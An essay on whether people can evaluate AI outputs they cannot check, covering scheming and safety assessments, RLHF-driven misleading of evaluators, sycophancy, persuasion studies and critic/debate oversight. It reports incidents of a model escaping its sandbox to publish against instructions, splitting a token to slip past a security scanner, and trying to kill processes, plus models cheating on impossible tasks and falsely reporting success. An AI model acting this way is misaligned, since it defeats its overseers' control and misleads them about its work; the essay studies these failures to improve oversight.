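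Something similar happened with AI-written proofs in February 2026. In an exercise called First Proof, a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers but kept the proofs secret for about a week while anyone could try the questions with AI. OpenAI published attempts at all ten and at first thought six were probably correct. After the mathematicians released their commentary and others checked the attempts, the company concluded that one of the six was wrong. Google DeepMind also claimed six solutions, based on the majority view of the experts it consulted, who disagreed about one of them.

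Six proofs, one of them withdrawn, are a small sample, and OpenAI was judging its own model's work in a hurry. The correction also came quickly. Specialists can usually agree that a step in a proof is bad once someone points to it, and a machine-checked proof leaves even less room for doubt. The mathematicians also had their own proofs to compare with. Nobody will have one for a theorem that no human has proved, though a specialist can still check the steps one by one. An administrator judging a superhuman plan for her hospital can check the arithmetic in the budget, but there is no comparable way to check whether the staff will cooperate.

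## Outputs whose results come late or cannot be undone

The "I'll know it when I see it" assumption requires people to notice defects while there is still time and money to correct them. A client can try a new payroll screen in minutes. She enters a week's hours for an invented employee, sees that the overtime is missing, and has the programmer fix it the same afternoon. Trying a ten-year research strategy would take ten years and the whole budget. If it failed, she might well recognize the failure, but she couldn't get the ten years back.

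Prototypes are less useful for strategies than for software. A prototype of a payroll program is a payroll program, so if it gets a wage wrong, the client sees an actual mistake. A prototype of a research strategy can only be something like a proposal, a forecast or a pilot project. Proposals and forecasts are predictions about what the strategy will achieve, so a client who finds one convincing has judged only the prediction. A one-year pilot of a ten-year strategy is better, since part of the strategy is carried out, but somebody still has to predict the other nine years from the first.

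### Delay, attribution and irreversibility

Slow results leave fewer chances to correct anything. Suppose again that each round of trials exposes 30% of the remaining visible flaws, and that people fix all of those. The number left after ten years depends on how long they have to wait for results:

| Wait for results | Rounds in ten years | Visible flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 3% |
| 2 years | 5 | 17% |
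| 5 years | 2 | 49% |
| 10 years | 1 | 70% |

Mistakes also pile up during the wait. If a hospital adopts one AI-written treatment guideline a month and it takes five years to learn whether a guideline works, the hospital will have adopted about 60 before it knows whether the first one works. Slow results are a problem for training AI too. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), developers could in principle train a system on whether its business strategies eventually made money, but they would wait a long time for each result and get few of them.

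Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, gives leaded gasoline as a historical example. A short test could show that engines ran more smoothly on it. The harm to people's health took much longer to appear, and a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal it, which is in effect what happened. The example isn't perfect, because some public-health experts warned in the 1920s that the exhaust would slowly poison people. But they couldn't yet point to the results, while drivers could already feel the smoother engine.

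Even when the result arrives, people may not know what caused it. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines a company where 100 workers each build one part of a product that works only if every part does. The project is too expensive to repeat. The product launches and fails, and the worker who built one of the connectors can't tell, even in hindsight, whether he did his job correctly.

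Some invented numbers show how little he learns. If each worker independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the product fails 63% of the time. Given that it failed, the chance that this worker made a mistake is

$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99^{100}} \approx 1.6\%.$$

So the failure of the whole project raises his estimate from 1% to 1.6%. Wentworth claims only that finding the fault would be a large and expensive project of its own, not that nobody could do it. Air accident investigators often find the fault with the help of wreckage and flight recorders.

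A commenter replied that undetected mistakes needn't be catastrophic if the system can tolerate some errors. If the product in this example could survive any three mistakes, it would work 98% of the time. Customers would benefit greatly, but the company would learn even less about its workers, since most of their mistakes would no longer cause a failure.

People cannot correct some mistakes even when they notice them quickly and know the cause. A surgeon who removes the wrong kidney may find out within the hour and know exactly how it happened.

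### Judgments that have to be right the first time

Scientists often misjudge new ideas, as physicists did when they believed in the aether, but science has progressed anyway. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to iteration. Researchers propose several hypotheses, build on them, discover that some are wrong and revise them, so no single reviewer has to be right. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where it is harder to be confident in results. Even with iteration, a field can become less credible for a while.

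Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, can't rely on this kind of correction. They have in mind a plan in which AI systems gradually take over the research, with each generation helping people decide whether the next is safe. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Before deploying a new AI system, developers need to know whether it is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.
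2. They can't safely test this directly, because they would have to put the system where it could do serious harm and see whether it does.
3. They therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge what the results imply about the new system. Human judgment on such questions is systematically unreliable.
4. In most fields, later results would expose a bad judgment. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, and the consequences could be catastrophic.
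5. So whoever makes these judgments, human or AI, has to make them well the first time.

A safety assessment can also be too optimistic even when every study behind it is competent. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and none of them can detect scheming if that theory is wrong. If the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten miss the scheming system is at least 5%. Someone who combines the studies without noticing the shared theory will be far too confident, and reading each study more carefully may not help.

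The plan also requires many such assessments in a row. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a system, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations is about 40%. After a mistake, later assessments might be less reliable, because a scheming system would be helping to produce them.

Griffin (2026) calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note to colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Griffin suggests that a lack of tasks whose outcomes provide reasonably safe feedback could make alignment research harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable. In capabilities research, if a new training method fails to improve a system's test scores, the developers lose some money and try another.

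The need to be right the first time applies to decisions to deploy a system that could do irreparable damage. Researchers can make any number of mistakes with weaker systems first, so the strength of the argument depends on how well the lessons carry over to stronger ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they will carry over well. Today's systems are often easy to catch, they note, because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways, and methods that work on such systems may not work on superhuman ones. Nobody has tested this on superhuman alignment research, so their doubts are reasonable but unproven.

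### What trial and error leaves out

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it until it works. Wentworth thinks that if this is enough to make AI safe, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on cases where it isn't enough. It fails, for example, when training teaches a system to hide its problems or when people don't know what to look for.

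Suppose someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works as promised, and the owner shares the plans online. Nobody thinks to ask whether the generator can easily be turned into a bomb. The AI system would have truthfully said yes, but it had no reason to bring this up. The generator would pass every test of how well it produces power, and by the time people discover that it can be made into a bomb, it is too late to withdraw the plans.

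An AI adviser could suggest questions to ask, but the evaluator then has to judge the adviser. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy run water through a heap of dung and mix the runoff with coal and sulfur. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode. Another assures him that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right. To find out by experiment, he would have to mix explosives in his own yard, following instructions from an adviser he has no particular reason to trust.

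He could, however, make a thimbleful and light it from a distance. Many dangers can be tested on a small scale like this, which partly answers Wentworth. But such a test works only if the small version behaves like the large one and somebody suspects the right danger, which is why burning a thimbleful of leaded gasoline would not have revealed its harm.

People who don't know what to look for can also consult an expert, but choosing one raises the same problem. Someone who knows little about software can't easily tell a good engineer from a bad one. Wentworth argues that she can't correct a bad choice if she can't see that it was bad. She might find out that she chose the wrong engineer when a payroll program fails to pay people, but an expert on ten-year strategies could retire before any of those strategies fail.

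Wentworth also quotes an example from Paul Christiano, his opponent in the argument about air conditioners. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. But no one can learn by trial and error how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Trial and error will therefore improve persuasion much faster than advice.

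But Wentworth's division into worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails makes it easy to forget that iteration usually works to some degree. Even slow, incomplete iteration can remove many problems, and researchers can sometimes find a small, safe version of a question that seemed untestable. A later post, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI system that mostly accepts correction and carefully work toward one that accepts it fully. But even this post calls it reckless to try to build a superintelligence of that kind and says the attempt would probably fail.

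### Why Carlsmith is more hopeful

Carlsmith thinks developers have a real chance of safely automating alignment research, because people can evaluate much of it. He compares how different fields judge new work. In some, researchers try to raise a measurable score, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In sciences like biology, researchers ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or whether an explanation fits the other evidence. These researchers have still made clear progress, because they can test an explanation's predictions in further experiments. Mathematicians can't run experiments on most theorems, but they have reliable ways to check a proof.

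Carlsmith worries most about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and they don't get to see the answer afterward. People who agree on the results of an experiment often keep disagreeing about such questions indefinitely. Even a theory as abstract as Einstein's relativity isn't conceptual research in this sense, because it made predictions that others could test.

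Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science. For example, researchers can deliberately train a model to have a hidden flaw and check whether a detection method finds it. He is cautiously optimistic that developers mainly need more work of this kind to build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Those systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods, including methods for judging conceptual work. Since companies also want to automate research in biology and other sciences, he expects many people to work on the same evaluation problems.

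He sees limits to this. The safety case for a new system is partly conceptual, since someone must combine many findings into one estimate of risk. Mistakes in other sciences may also do less harm, and automation there may come too late to help. Scheming AI systems could corrupt the evidence about how far to trust them. Even if the research goes well, developers may not allow enough time for it.

Carlsmith is more convincing about individual experiments, which other researchers can repeat and criticize, but nobody can repeat a deployment that ends in catastrophe, so Bowkis and colleagues are more convincing about the final safety assessment. Carlsmith hopes that people can do most of the remaining conceptual work themselves, at least until AI systems match the best human experts. That would keep AI's unfamiliar mistakes out of that work, but people have often got judgments of this kind wrong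 too.

### What OpenAI noticed only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which developers noticed failures early enough to correct most of what had gone wrong. The company had built a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model while monitoring what it did, and found unwanted behavior that pre-deployment tests had missed.

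In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a way to use fewer. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions, which called for a pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and then submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

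OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but others had already seen the method. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This did no obvious harm, since the method only made training more efficient. But if the pull request had contained the design of a dangerous virus, closing it would not have taken the design back from people who had seen it.

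In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program rejoin them while running, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so someone approving them one at a time might never have noticed that the model was getting around the scanner.

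OpenAI suspended use of the model and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model further, partly to remember its instructions during long sessions, which it had been getting worse at.
- It added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done and to intervene.

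OpenAI then recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. But the model doesn't necessarily do the same thing twice, and the recreated situations weren't exact copies, as the company acknowledges. A run in which nothing went wrong could therefore mean that the safeguards had worked or that the model hadn't tried anything. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which timed out before it took effect.

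OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. That is a short period, and the company could report only what it noticed. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the failures occurred before or after the changes, and nobody outside the company checked its account.

Still, OpenAI found mistakes that its tests had missed, and it changed the system before giving more people access. The failures showed up within hours or days, and little of the damage was permanent. The cause was also easy to identify because the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. Evaluators would have none of these advantages if a research strategy stopped making sense in its fourth year without any obvious sign.

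### How people can find out sooner

OpenAI's experience is a good argument for staged deployment, in which a few people use a system first and more people get access if nothing goes wrong. But a clean first stage can miss rare failures, and it reveals little about later uses that don't resemble the early ones. A one-year trial of leaded gasoline in a few hundred cars would have looked successful, and a scheming system might behave well until it had more access. Some decisions also can't be made in stages. Two hospitals can't merge their emergency departments for a random 1% of patients, although they can try smaller changes, such as sharing a laundry.

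Simulation avoids real harm and can cover years in minutes. It works best when people have already compared the simulator with reality, as engineers have done for aircraft. A simulated hospital may run out of beds every February under a reorganization plan, which is a good reason to reject the plan. But the simulated nurses behave as the programmer expects, so the simulation can't reveal that real nurses will unexpectedly resign. If the same AI system wrote the plan and the simulation, both may contain the same mistake.

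Evaluators can also judge the work step by step, before the outcome is known. This helps most with attribution. The company with 100 workers could have tested each part before the launch, provided it knew what each part should do, and its records would have given investigators somewhere to start. A team with a ten-year strategy can meet every yearly milestone, such as hiring staff or publishing first results, and still fail, because whoever chose the milestones had to predict what leads to success. In OpenAI's example of the divided token, someone could approve every step and still object to the combined result. A monitor that looks at the whole sequence can catch more of these cases, but it still has to recognize where the sequence is heading, which is easier when the result is a stolen password than when it is a bad research program.

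Perhaps the most promising way to test human judgment is to use completed research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest collecting projects whose results appeared after an AI model's training data ends, so the model can't already know them. Researchers could then give non-experts an AI assistant and see which ways of working together lead to the correct results. They could also give an AI agent the notes and code from an unfinished stage of a project and compare its progress with what the human team did next. In either case, people can learn within days how good a judgment was, although the original research took years.

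The test's usefulness depends on the projects collected for it. The people taking part may have heard how a project turned out, even if the AI model hasn't. Projects with clear results are also easier to include than those still in dispute, so the test probably leaves out the questions that people judge worst. A small collection also gives an imprecise score. An evaluator who judges 30 of 40 past projects correctly could have a true accuracy from about 60% to 86%. And nearly all the projects are human work, with human kinds of mistakes, so her score may not show how well she would judge research by a superhuman system.

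## When outputs are selected for winning approval

The remaining premise is that the producer does not favor defects that the evaluator won't notice. This is roughly true of most contractors. An electrician who wires a kitchen makes some mistakes that the owner will see and some that she won't, but what she can see has little effect on which ones he makes. The clinic's programmer had a reason to neglect what the manager wouldn't notice, but he had only one client and one week.

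RLHF applies the same pressure, sometimes across tens of thousands of judgments. Training makes an error less common when evaluators notice it. An unnoticed error earns as much reward as a right answer, so training doesn't remove it, and if the error makes the answer look better, training makes it more common. This can happen without anyone intending it, as it did with the 2017 robot hand that only appeared to be grasping something.

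### How approval can rise while quality stands still

Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are wrong, and the evaluator accepts every right output and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 outputs, she accepts 76, of which 6, or about 8%, are wrong.

The developers then train the model on her approval. Suppose 30% of its outputs are still wrong, but she now catches only 20% of those. Of every 100 outputs, she approves the 70 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so her approval rate rises to 94%, and about 26% of what she approves is wrong.

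If $w$ is the share of outputs that are wrong and $c$ is the share of those that she catches, then

$$\text{approval} = 1 - wc, \qquad \text{share of approved outputs that are wrong} = \frac{w(1-c)}{1-wc}.$$

Approval therefore rises if the model makes fewer errors, and also if it makes errors that are harder to notice. The developers can't tell from the approval rate which of these has happened:

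| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Approval | Approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 80% | 76% | 8% |
| After training, errors harder to notice | 30% | 20% | 94% | 26% |
| After training, fewer errors | 7.5% | 80% | 94% | 2% |

The share of right outputs fell in the earlier base-rate example, but it stays the same in the middle row here, where the evaluator instead catches fewer of the wrong outputs.

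The formula also suggests when training is likely to go wrong. At the starting figures, getting one more output in 100 right raises approval by 0.8 points, while lowering her catch rate by one percentage point raises it by only 0.3. If both changes are equally easy, training on approval mostly makes the outputs better. Once she catches only 20% of errors, the same changes raise approval by 0.2 and 0.3 points, so making errors less noticeable now raises approval more than removing them. This happens when $w$ is larger than $c$, that is, when tasks are hard and evaluators miss many errors. The two changes are rarely equally easy, so this is only a rough guide. But it shows how the same training could improve answers to everyday questions and make a model more misleading on questions that its users can't check.

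Training can also make an evaluator's track record out of date. Suppose she caught 80% of the errors in a test last year, but those errors came from a model that had not yet learned from her verdicts. Testing her again with planted errors might not show that her catch rate has fallen, because those errors weren't selected for getting past her. Measuring her current catch rate requires testing her on the trained model's own errors, in tasks with known answers.

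### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. They saw the passage and the model's choice, with an argument for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long for most people to read in that time. Another ten evaluators, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they made up. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

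Live evaluators would have been too expensive during training, so the researchers used substitutes. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained to predict people's judgments of arguments about such questions and the other trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each task, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

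| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely increased in any of the three cases. Approval rose mainly because evaluators accepted wrong outputs more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. They were trying at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both the original and the trained model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

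In one programming task, the untrained model wrote a clearly organized program, and its evaluator easily found the mistake. The trained model wrote a tangle of nested loops that its evaluator couldn't follow. That evaluator relied on tests instead and approved the program after it passed every test they wrote. But it passed only 27% of the task's official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58%. On a reading question about academic publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

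Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the substitutes for approval. Those models got more answers right, and false acceptances rose much less. Since the training method was otherwise the same, this suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the rise in false acceptances seen with the substitutes.

They also found some support for the worry about planted errors. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had identified bad programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

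### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious problems in the code behind the reading experiment. The code cut the stories so short that, as GPT-4o estimated, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was given none of the story, and scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. The original paper mentions neither fact.

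When a model has to guess because it can't find the answer, a reward model that can't check the guess can only favor arguments that sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and argued for it.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could handle the longer text, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at around 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell during training as it had in their rerun of the original setup. So cutting the stories explains most of the lack of improvement, but the older model or its answer format probably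 contributed to the original result.

The correction covers only one of the three cases, the reading questions with the general reward model. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It had also limited program length, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task with longer limits.

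They did not repeat the human study either, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted fewer of the corrected model's wrong answers. It still got 28% of the questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers could have been just as convincing as before.

The evaluators did accept far more wrong outputs from the trained models, and that finding still stands. But the critique undermines the claim that standard RLHF has this effect, or at least one this large. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that much can be learned from this experiment about how strong the incentive is in practice.

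According to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because people with little time can't check everything either. This is a weak defense of shortening the stories shown to the model, since no sensible developer would train a model to answer questions about a text it can't see. It is a better defense of the reward model, because an evaluator judging a superhuman plan for a hospital may lack the knowledge needed to check it, and nobody can supply that knowledge as easily as Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text.

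Developers can also unknowingly give a model a task it can't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that recent models sometimes produce the appearance of success on tasks they can't do, though they don't show that training on human approval caused the behavior.

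The corrected experiment gave the story to both the model and the reward model, so it can't show what happens when the model has the facts and the evaluator doesn't. That situation is more likely with superhuman outputs.

### A shopping assistant with the facts in front of it

An experiment with shopping chatbots in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that situation. The chatbot had a table of products with their features and prices, but the customer couldn't see the features and had to ask. In one example, the customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three on offer was 8K. A chatbot trained on satisfaction ratings given at the end of the conversation replied that two of them were.

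The researchers trained a second version on ratings that came only after the rater had learned whether the purchase met the customer's needs. For both versions, another AI model played the customer during training. Two hundred people then tried one version or the other:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
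| Customer's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The customers were about equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. Liang and colleagues also scored each customer's outcome, with zero for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. Customers of the first chatbot averaged −0.16, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Their ratings at the end of the conversation had no detectable relation to these scores, while for the second chatbot, higher ratings went with better purchases.

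Real customers might give different feedback from the simulated ones used in training. Participants in the human study shopped to meet requirements that the researchers had assigned, and they read replies written in advance. The study compared two trained chatbots, so it doesn't show how an untrained one would have done. In the researchers' simulations, though, customers' purchases got worse as training on immediate ratings continued, while their satisfaction rose.

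A television is also a fairly easy case, because its owner can find out whether it has 8K resolution. A customer who buys a credence good, such as surgery on a limping dog, might never get the kind of information that lowered the second rating, so the first rating of 3.74 would be the only one anyone saw.

A chatbot can mislead customers using only true statements. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses that got a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. In a similar shopping test, four kinds of misleading language also became more common. One is paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could praise a television's sharp picture and bright colors to someone who needs 8K resolution, and leave out that the television only has 4K. An evaluator who checked each sentence would find no false statements.

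### The ChatGPT update that users preferred

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. Its responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives the fullest account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that separates the causes.

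Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual automatic tests, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, so there was no score to support their impression. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concern because users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

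The testers' reaction illustrates the "I'll know it when I see it" assumption. They noticed a real defect that the company's measurements had not detected, though they could not say exactly what was wrong. Some worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company overruled them because users' approval was easier to count.

OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its testers' unease is hard to judge, because the company doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they often had, a vague complaint would have been weak evidence, and acting on every such complaint would have delayed many good updates. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such impressions when necessary, even if the user data look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, which may catch the same defect next time but won't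 necessarily catch a new one.

The users weren't exactly mistaken either. A person who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer may be reporting accurately that she enjoyed it. But that doesn't mean the answer was good for her, and she can't see that the model is just as encouraging to someone about to quit a job in anger. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help more with flattery, which people may tire of, than with bad advice whose effects they never trace back to the chatbot.

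OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It could respond this quickly because the flattery was obvious once enough people used the model. If the update had made the model slightly better at defending wrong answers, the favorable ratings would have looked the same, but users would have noticed much less to complain about.

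### Persuasion that works without accuracy

A model's ability to win approval without being right depends partly on how persuasive it can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again.

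The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence per person, compared with 21 pence for an AI model.

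The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote messages of almost 300 words with hardly any delay, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model's messages to the length and speed of a debater's, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across the experiment's conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

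The results show that a model could win a lot of approval in ways that have little to do with accuracy, if training rewarded them. Simply adding more claims, true or not, might be enough. But the researchers had instructed these models to persuade and had not trained them on approval for the experiment, so the results don't show that RLHF teaches models to mislead.

Professional evaluators may be harder to persuade. The participants had come to discuss a policy, whereas Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators to find errors. Most political positions also can't be checked against a correct answer, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. The AI models' advantage over the human persuaders was only slightly smaller among more knowledgeable participants (5.4 points) than among less knowledgeable ones (7.0 points).

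When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically about ten months later, the AI models' effect had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is some comfort to people who worry about elections, but it helps less in training AI, because raters usually give their verdicts within minutes and the reward model learns from those verdicts.

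## Helping evaluators see what they would miss

The clinic manager can't tell a safe drug dose from a fatal one, but she might reject the fatal one if somebody pointed to it and told her what to check. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge outputs they couldn't judge reliably on their own. The helper is usually another AI system, since few people have the time or knowledge to check superhuman outputs. But that system can be wrong too, and it may be as persuasive as the models that beat the competitive debaters. So each method still requires the evaluator to recognize something for herself.

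### Critiques

In the simplest method, one AI system produces the output, a second looks for flaws in it, and the evaluator decides only whether each suspected flaw is real. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a useful critique of a program as one that gives an input that makes the program fail, the line where it fails, and the difference between what that line does and what the programmer intended.

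A critique of the clinic's program could read: "This greyhound weighs 66 pounds, but the program calculates its dose as if it weighed 66 kilograms." The manager can't judge the dose herself, but she can check this claim by weighing the dog and converting the units. Some flaws can't be checked this way. If a critique of a hospital plan predicts that the nurses will resign, the administrator has to judge that prediction as well as the plan's own.

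A critic's usefulness therefore depends on whether the evaluator can tell real flaws from invented ones. Let $a$ be the share of wrong outputs she catches alone, $k$ the share of the others in which the critic points to a real flaw, and $r$ the chance that a real flaw convinces her. Let $f$ be the share of right outputs in which the critic invents a flaw, and $b$ the chance that she believes it. If she never rejects a right output on her own, then

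$$\text{wrong outputs caught} = a + (1-a)kr, \qquad \text{right outputs rejected} = fb.$$

Suppose she catches only 20% of wrong outputs alone, $k$ is 70% and $f$ is 30%:

| | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 20% | 0% |
| She can check the critic's claims ($r$ = 90%, $b$ = 10%) | 70% | 3% |
| She can't, and believes half of them ($r$ = $b$ = 50%) | 48% | 15% |

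Even an evaluator who can't check the claims catches more errors than before, but she also rejects 15% of the correct outputs. If the critic starts to miss or invent more flaws, the evaluator's verdicts will get worse without her noticing.

In 2022, William Saunders, Leike and colleagues tested whether AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Some summaries were written by an AI model, some by people, and some by people who had been asked to include a subtle flaw. Evaluators found more flaws in all three kinds when they had the critiques, though Leike called the effect fairly subtle. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues reported that critiques also helped people find flaws in AI-written code. But critics can invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes in its review of this work. The review also mentions a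 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models are better critics but write outputs that are harder to criticize, so it isn't obvious that critics will keep up with the outputs they check.

In their own experiments, Elasky and colleagues used weaker AI models instead of people as judges. A stronger model solved a programming task or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In some runs, a second copy of the stronger model first examined the solution and could agree or disagree with it.

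Adding this critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Judges in these pairs also did much less checking overall when they had a critic. Five pairs are too few to show which of these problems mattered more, but the result suggests that evaluators can misuse a critic by letting it replace their own checking.

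A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument between the two models added nothing measurable. Skipping those rounds would save money on human evaluators' time.

### Training a critic to win

A critic may become less honest if developers reward it for convincing the judge. But a critic that improves along with the model it criticizes might stop that model from learning to hide its errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One model learned both to solve problems and to criticize solutions, while a weaker model served as the judge and never changed. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share.

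Without a critic, training went wrong as we would expect from the earlier approval formula. The judge accepted more and more solutions, while the share that were correct rose and then fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more in practice than the small two-point gain because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

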